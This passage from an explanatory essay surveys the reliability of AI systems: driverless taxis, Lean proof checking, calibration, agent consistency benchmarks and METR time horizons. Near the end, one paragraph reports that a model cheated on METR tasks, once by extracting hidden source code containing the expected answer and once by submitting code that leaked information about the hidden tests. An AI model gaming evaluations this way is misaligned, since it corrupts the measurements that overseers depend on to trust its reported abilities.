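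Rare events inside the domain have exposed gaps. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road. The company suspended its service and explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late.

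Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each need a minute of help twice a day. That is 1,600 minutes of help in a 1,440-minute day, so on average about one car needs help at any moment, and a team of ten could easily cope. But if a power cut makes 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last car waits about 20 minutes. Testing each car on its own would miss the problem. The software could handle dark signals, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of them at once.

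School buses are a different problem because the law is clear. Drivers must generally stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Several happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the fault, and in December the company issued a recall to update the software again.

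The written rule did not prevent the illegal passes, because a car still has to recognise the bus and its signals from every angle and then respond correctly in traffic. Waymo's crash comparison did not reveal the fault because it counts only crashes, and a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone. The taxis can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still make an error that would fail a learner on a driving test.

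### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A well-known false proof that 1 = 2 starts with two equal numbers, a and b, and at one point divides both sides of an equation by a − b. A hurried reader may not notice that this is division by zero. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists, so the kernel rejects the step.

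A very unreliable prover can therefore produce reliable results. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The kernel discards the other 299 or so using almost no computation. A household assistant that was right 1% of the time would be useless, because nothing would stop its wrong commands from reaching the lights.

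In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read carefully. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it with computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because the proof could be checked this way, nobody had to trust Claude or know how often it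 had been wrong while working on it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's mathematical library already defined in only a few lines: apart from certain known exceptions, every point where a particular function equals zero has a real part of ½. Mathematicians could read those lines and the definitions behind them without reading the proof.

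Other statements are easier to get wrong. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who used natural numbers to write a theorem about bank balances could get a valid proof of something false about overdrafts. The kernel can't detect this, because the mistake is in the theorem's statement.

The guarantee also covers only proofs that the kernel accepts. A prover may search for a month without finding one, and nothing in the kernel's check shows whether another month would help. This failure is much safer than MYCIN's confident advice about cholera, because a mathematician without a proof at least knows that the problem is still open.

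### Which ingredient mattered

The four tasks were dependable to different degrees and for different reasons.

| Task | What people specified | What they left open | Main source of dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | The grid, the quantities and the score | Storms unlike any in the data | Stable physics and plentiful feedback |
| Go | Legal moves and the winner | How the opponent plays | Vast practice, but only against similar play |
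| Driverless taxis | Permitted streets and conditions | Events on those streets | Restricted conditions, with remote help |
| Lean proofs | Every valid step | Whether the statement is the intended one | An exact checker |

Tight specification is not enough to make a learned system dependable. People know the rules of Go exactly and can only measure the weather approximately, yet the Go program KataGo is not more dependable than a weather model when an opponent looks for its weaknesses. A weather model faces no opponent searching for its blind spots, and the physics of a storm in one ocean largely applies in another. The specification of a weather forecast matters mainly because it lets people measure errors every day and correct them.

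Go and Lean both have exact checks, but for different things. A Go program can instantly check whether a move is legal, but a legal move can still be bad, and the final score arrives too late to take back a blunder. Lean's kernel checks that a proof is correct, which is what people want from a proof, before anyone relies on it. This is much more valuable than an exact score. The contest to predict children's lives also had an exact score, but it could only show how poor the predictions were.

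## Why are the failures hard to foresee?

Researchers found KataGo's weakness with rings of stones only when they trained a second program to look for weaknesses. Whether such failures can be foreseen depends on who is trying, although critics of learned systems often say they cannot be. A designer can run tests before launch, while a user usually has only a handful of earlier answers to go on. The system itself can attach a confidence estimate to each output, which would let it issue a warning or decline to act.

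### What tests tell the designer

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) argued that "brittle" describes deep neural networks poorly. The word implies that a system works well within some bounds and breaks easily outside them, and he thought neither was guaranteed.

Image classifiers have fallen far short of the failure rates that safety standards allow. The best classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than 1% of photographs, even when they were allowed five guesses for each and the photographs resembled their training data. A camera that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To meet even the loosest numerical limit in aviation, one failure per thousand hours, the classifier could make only one error in 36 million images. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in N takes about 3N trials without a failure. Here that means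 108 million images, all drawn from the conditions of use.

Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blurring or darkening them, at ten strengths each, then ran five standard networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the damage increased, though in some cases it fell more steeply. He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 5.2% of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings (human listeners got 5.8% wrong), 22.9% with Indian accents (humans 22.2%) and 21.6% with background noise (humans 11.8%).

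A gradual decline is good news for a designer, who can measure the error at several distances from the training data and combine the results. Suppose 70% of a recogniser's work will be clear speech, 20% Indian accents and 10% noisy rooms:

expected error = 0.7 × 5.2% + 0.2 × 22.9% + 0.1 × 21.6% = 10.4%

It is hard to know how often a system will meet each kind of situation, and an estimate of its overall performance leaves out any situation that nobody listed. Lohn proposed that certifiers estimate how often a system will meet inputs at each distance from its training data, perhaps with rough labels such as "near" and "very far". But distance is hard to define. His networks performed better with one large patch over a photograph than with many small ones covering the same area, so the area covered is not enough to predict how much performance will drop.

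A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures. A classifier might switch from right to wrong on each of 1,000 photographs at a different strength of blur. If those strengths are evenly spread, accuracy will fall in a straight line as blur increases. The designer then knows how many photographs will fail at each strength, but not which ones.

Some systems also give different results when a tester repeats a test. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. A tool that fails outright on one run in ten would complete three runs without such a failure 73% of the time.

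### Predicting success on a single question

The nearest thing to an answer to Lohn is a method that predicts failures case by case. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such predictors for 15 language models:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, or of knowledge in a given field. Most ratings run from 0 to 5.
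2. The tester runs the model under study on 16,108 rated questions and records which ones it gets right.
3. A simple statistical program learns to predict success from the ratings, plus an estimate of how easy the answer is to guess.

If a model succeeds only half the time on questions that need level-2 reasoning, the program will predict that it will fail on a question that needs level-4 reasoning, and a reader can see why from the ratings.

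On questions from familiar tasks, the predictions had an average AUC of 0.84, meaning they ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 84% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the predictor's training, and to 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A model's average accuracy, the figure most buyers see, has an AUC of 0.5 as a predictor because it is the same for every question.

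These results are useful but fall well short of a guarantee. If the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, flagging 80% of the failures means also flagging about 29% of the successes at an AUC of 0.84, and about 46% at 0.75. The predictor is itself a learned system, and it gets worse on unfamiliar material, where designers most need it. The questions also had definite answers, and few tested the kind of interaction that a household assistant or a driverless car has to handle.

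Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the version published in Nature, claims an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is a different measure from accuracy and applies to familiar tasks, the easiest setting.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. When a well-calibrated kitchen controller is 80% sure that somebody wants light, somebody does want light 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

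calibration error = weighted average of |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the controller is 95% sure on 60 occasions and right on 48 of them (80%). On another 40 occasions it is 60% sure and right on 24 (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. Weighted by their shares of the 100 occasions, they give a calibration error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. If people want light half the time, a controller that always predicts a 50% chance that they want it is perfectly calibrated but does not help decide when to switch on the light.

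### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can rise as a system moves away from anything it has been trained on. Suppose the controller uses only a brightness reading, measured in standard deviations from the boundary between "light wanted" and "not wanted", and training has given this reading a weight of 2. For a reading x units on the bright side, its confidence that nobody wants light is

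confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2x))

A lighting controller assigns an 88% probability that nobody wants light when a sensor reading is one unit to the bright side of its decision boundary, and 99.995% at five units. If the readings follow a bell curve centred on the boundary, only about one in 3.5 million lies five or more units out on the bright side. A controller that takes a reading every minute from October to January collects about 177,000, so it has probably never had one that far out. If low sun then shines straight onto the sensor one June evening while the table is in shade, the controller will put the probability that nobody wants light close to 100%. Its formula measures the reading's distance from the boundary and ignores how much data lay nearby.

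Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network behaves the same way. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its score for each answer is a linear formula.
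2. If we keep multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region, the scores for different answers grow at different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit. (This fails only if two answers have formulas with identical slopes, which is very unlikely after normal training.)
4. The network converts the gap into a confidence with an exponential function like the one above, so its confidence in the leading answer approaches 100%.

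Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, but this does not help far from the training data. If we divide the controller's score by two, its confidence at five units falls to 99.3%, but at ten units it is back to 99.995%.

Hein and colleagues state the theorem's limits. It requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also does not apply to every learned system. In an older design, the radial basis function network, scores depend on closeness to the training examples, and far from those examples confidence spreads evenly over the possible answers. Builders can also modify ReLU networks to reduce overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained theirs to be unsure about images of random noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing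 Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class to the possible answers rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

None of these repairs would help with concept shift, as in the example of the cot in the kitchen. The readings there are the same as before, so even a system that measured its distance from the training data perfectly would detect nothing unusual.

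### Calibration after conditions change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on images, text and advertising data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* With every method, calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on held-out data, but its benefit shrank as the shift grew, and it made results worse on the advertising data. Ensembles, which average several networks, did best overall, and five networks gave most of the gain.

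*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models are, unexpectedly, less confident than they should be on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points. On a new collection of photographs, calibration error fell by 2 to 4 points for the recent models but rose by 2 to 5 points for older ones.

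This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a model is 77% sure on average and right 86% of the time. If a shift in the data cuts its accuracy to 77%, it will look perfectly calibrated even though its confidence hasn't changed. Recalibrating on familiar data removes the initial underconfidence, which had acted as a safety margin. On the most badly corrupted photographs, recalibrating with temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent network, by 3.4 points. Underconfidence is still the safer fault in many uses, but Hekler and colleagues also found that conclusions from ordinary photographs carried over poorly to medical images.

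*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied 420 models on eight tasks under real changes, such as new scanners and new locations. Models adapted from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, before and after the change. Ensembles improved calibration further. However, methods that improved calibration after a change often made it worse on familiar data, so a builder may have to choose which conditions to favour.

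The remaining errors can be large in satellite imagery. Another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models on images with added cloud. One model had a calibration error of 40.0 points under fairly heavy cloud. Temperature scaling on clear images left the error at 40.3, since clear images contain no information about how cloud affects the model. Ensembles helped only partly. A builder could have included cloudy images in the calibration data, but that again requires foreseeing the condition.

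### Language models predicting their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to state how likely they were to complete each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where they also overestimated their success less.

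The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract or none would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. A model that puts its chances at 70% expects to gain 40 cents, but if its real chances are 40%, it loses 20 cents on average.

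Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. In longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This is a problem because people most want a warning before an agent has spent hours on a task it can't finish.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available parameters, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. The other two, both small, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2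 succeeded on 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen on none.

Having a model check the work afterwards does not reliably catch failures. On another task, Qwen succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. When each model had to pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen on the easier benchmark, the small models achieved 28% to 31% of the possible improvement over picking at random. GLM-5.2, the stronger model, was clearly better at recognising failure, but it still achieved only 53%.

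### What users expect

People who see an assistant do one thing well tend to assume it can do similar things. This assumption works reasonably well with people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

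A more capable model can perform worse in use when users misjudge what it can do. Imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They reasonably assume that the second model can do all three subjects. If they give it equal numbers of questions on each, it gets a third of them wrong.

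Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, correctly tracked which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the survey to estimate what people would expect, then scored those expectations against the real answers of eight models. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best when trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, but worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

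That gap is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence for the ranking. The scores are more informative. Because the weights are so lopsided, each score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. People would therefore have given each model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that it went on to fail, which suggests that they had little idea where either model would go wrong.

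People cannot safely assume that a model will answer easy questions correctly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text-editing tasks, which they graded by how hard people expected them to be. Harder questions did produce more errors, but larger models improved mainly on hard and medium questions and continued to make mistakes on easy ones. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail on "Add 3913 and 92". Users therefore had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty, although GPT-4 came close to being reliable on the easier science questions.

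Older, cruder models often gave no usable answer, which at least alerted the user. Developers then trained models to be more helpful, and plausible wrong answers replaced many of these non-answers. Study participants who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They checked reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

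All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and none reasoned at length before answering, so the error rates are out of date. The findings about people are likely to last longer, since users have more reason to stop checking a model's answers when the model is better.

### Failures that somebody could have foreseen

Some well-known failures were foreseeable, but people ignored the signs. Google's engineers had removed searches about high school basketball from their flu tracker by hand, so they knew it could track winter instead of flu. A flu outbreak outside the usual season was an obvious test. Once the tracker's estimates had exceeded the official figures for a few months, further overestimates were easy to predict, whatever the cause.

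Epic's first sepsis model learned from the time when doctors intervened, and anyone who knew this could have asked whether it would give doctors any new information. By 2021 an outside evaluation had shown that the model missed most cases, yet more than 100 organisations were still using it four years later. Some of them may have had good local results, so continued use does not prove that they ignored the evidence.

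Waymo's later violations involving school buses were foreseeable after the first ones. The company knew about the fault and had updated the software, but the update did not fix it.

Other cases don't fit the sceptic's reply. Strong Go players had no reason to suspect that a superhuman program would overlook the capture of a large ring of stones. Researchers still can't say what in the silent parts of the NeuroVoz recordings let a classifier predict Parkinson's disease.

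Hindsight makes warnings look more useful than they were. If a safety review lists 500 things that might go wrong and five of them do, someone can truthfully say afterwards that the reviewers foresaw all five. But before launch, a warning picked at random from that list had a 1% chance of coming true, and the builder had to decide which ones to spend money on.

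## Do larger and more general models remove the brittleness?

A builder who can't tell which of 500 warnings to take seriously might hope to avoid the choice by training on data varied enough to include most of the 500 situations. The training data for a kitchen controller from one household between October and January includes no June evenings or crawling babies, but data from a million households includes many examples of both. On this view, brittleness comes mostly from narrow data, so general models, which learn from a large share of the text and pictures on the internet, should be much less brittle.

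A program can learn from a million households' data what people with babies usually want, but not that one particular family put a cot in the kitchen yesterday. Many failures don't involve such private facts, though, and there is good evidence, mostly from image recognition, that larger and more general models can reduce them.

### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, an image model trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with the text that came with them. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. It can therefore label ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

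Ordinary models trained on ImageNet mostly lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set made the same way. CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ordinary and changed conditions, averaged over seven datasets.

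Models that score better before a shift usually score better after it too, so a high score on changed photographs may only mean that a model is good in general. To separate the two, researchers measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line that ordinary models follow:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose CLIP and an ordinary model both score 75% on ImageNet. If the trend line for ordinary models predicts 63% on ImageNetV2 and CLIP scores 69%, CLIP's effective robustness is the difference, 6 points. Fang and colleagues write that years of work on better algorithms had produced no such gain on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

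CLIP's developers had reason to expect this, because a model that never trained on ImageNet can't have learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet. Likewise, a general controller that was never trained on data from the family with the radio can't have learned to follow their radio.

### Was it the data or the method?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so researchers disagreed about why it succeeded. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the variety of the images, learning from text, the use of captions at test time, and the matching procedure. Training set size was already an unlikely cause, because changing it moves a model along the line rather than off it.

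To test the effect of text on robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model to match the pictures with their text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Learning from text gave no extra robustness. In another experiment, they used pictures from a more varied web collection and replaced the language model with a simple search for each class name in the captions. The resulting classifier performed about as well as one trained the way CLIP is.

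They conclude that the variety of the pictures explains nearly all of the gain. Text helps indirectly, because builders can use the captions people have already written instead of consistent labels, and so can collect many more kinds of pictures. The caption experiment compared weak models (the best text-trained one got 31.5% on ImageNet), so applying its result to a strong model assumes the pattern holds. Later work supports the result, however. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP-style models trained on any of six large web collections were robust to changes from ImageNet, while those trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were not.

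This supports the hopeful case fairly literally, because one of the test collections consists of black-and-white sketches, and a model trained on 400 million web pictures has presumably seen plenty of sketches. Pictures that are a shift for an ImageNet model may be ordinary for CLIP. CLIP may even have seen some of the test pictures during training. OpenAI checked for overlap, but *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders can't repeat the check because OpenAI kept the training data private.

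CLIP's advantage disappears on some other changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were no more robust than standard ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs to which researchers added noise, blur and similar damage.

Adapting a general model to a specific task also removes some of its robustness. When researchers train a robust CLIP model further on ImageNet, its effective robustness falls, though *Interpreting CLIP* found that much of it remained. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) describes how training on the target data can raise accuracy on that data and weaken the model elsewhere. This matters in practice because most builders who use a general model adapt it this way.

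### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton asked whether two years of progress had made agents more dependable or only more often right. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

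The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and may change a booking or issue a refund. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions:

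- They had a language model write five rewordings of each instruction.
- They made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%.
- They altered the format of the data that tools returned, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

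To score consistency, they took the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task, p, and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.8² = 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. (The formula is one minus the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), divided by its largest possible value, ¼.)

Averaged over tasks, the score can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. For example, two agents might both be right 90% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Its consistency is 1, and its users can learn what to avoid, as the household did with the four phrases its template assistant rejected. The other has a 90% chance of success at every task, so its score is 0.64 and its users can't learn which tasks to avoid, because any task might fail.

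With only five runs, erratic agents score higher than they should. An agent with a true 50% chance of success at every task would average 0.2 instead of zero, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to none.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents. The table averages these scores for the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents.

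| Measure | Least accurate five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Share of accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Telling successes from failures (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
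| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Agents coped well with broken tools, usually by trying again or finding another way. They coped less well with reworded requests, even though rewording breaks nothing. With a score of 0.89, an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks as originally written would succeed at about 71% after rewording. The effect was worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded request on τ-bench still leads to the same few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and the error then grows.

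Calibration and rule-keeping improved the most. Recent agents estimate their overall success rate much more accurately, but they are not much better at predicting which tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, had an AUC of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

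Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.87 for the highest. The improvement looks small as a gain of 0.18, but larger as a reduction of more than half in the distance from a perfect score.

Some of the gain simply reflects higher accuracy. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy and would appear more predictable just by being right more often. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are separate qualities. The claim that progress has been slow is better supported for consistency and robustness to rewording, where the most accurate agents are only slightly ahead.

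Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one set of software per benchmark to connect each model to its tools. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the language model that checked for broken rules can make mistakes. Switching off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

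### Newer models

The tracker has no scores for the strongest models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Other tests of recent models measure related qualities, but not consistency itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. That is a demanding standard from a single employer, and a model could fall short of it but still be reliable at easier work.

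In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

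In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, the kind of mistake that makes people rephrase a request.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it, not by how long the AI agent takes, which is usually much shorter. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five.

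For GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and we can use it to see what a stricter standard would mean. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, then

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so 4 = (137 ÷ 25)ᵏ, which gives k = 0.81. The rest follows:

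| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last figure is rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the table shows how people can call the same agent both impressive and unreliable.

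A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, some of which a model may solve every time and others never. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. Success seems to be less consistent on longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that of 19 software tasks expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

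Horizons at a fixed success rate are growing quickly. In May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* on the trade site Blockchain.News. That is more than seven times the figure for GPT-5 nine months earlier. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have risen together. If the 99% horizon grew by the same factor, it would have risen from about 30 seconds to between three and four minutes.

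These results come from unusually tidy tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program, and it has found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result. Cotra's most striking examples are agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which are also very well-specified kinds of software. So progress has been fastest under the conditions that critics say learned systems need.

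Stronger models are better at cheating on tests, a behavior closely related to shortcut learning, so even a precise score can be misleading. METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

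### Robots in homes they have never seen

Household robots offer a physical test of whether more general models are less brittle, because homes vary. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The company trained it on data from robots in about 100 homes, from other robots and from the web, then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

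The robot performed better in new homes as the number of training homes rose. With about 100 training homes, it did this set of chores roughly as well as a version that had trained on the test homes themselves.

The robot was still not dependable. A robot can do equally well in new and familiar homes and still fail too often in both. The scores gave partial credit for unfinished chores, and the company reported trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cupboards that were hard to open. Sometimes the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

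### Would enough capability make reliability work unnecessary?

Some people argue that researchers should keep raising accuracy and not treat reliability as a separate goal, because consistency and the other parts of reliability will improve with it. A model that is always right is also always consistent, handles every rewording of a question and can truthfully claim complete confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model but argue that it doesn't help with real ones. Developers move to harder tasks as models improve, so agents continue to work on tasks they sometimes fail. Two agents with the same accuracy can then differ greatly in how easy they are to use safely.

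A more modest version of the reply is that people can perhaps live with an agent that is right 99% of the time, even if the other 1% is unpredictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, three of the study's team, answer in *New Paper*, an article about the study, that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and that language-model agents are not on course to reach that level. They admit that they may be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in reliability scores continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

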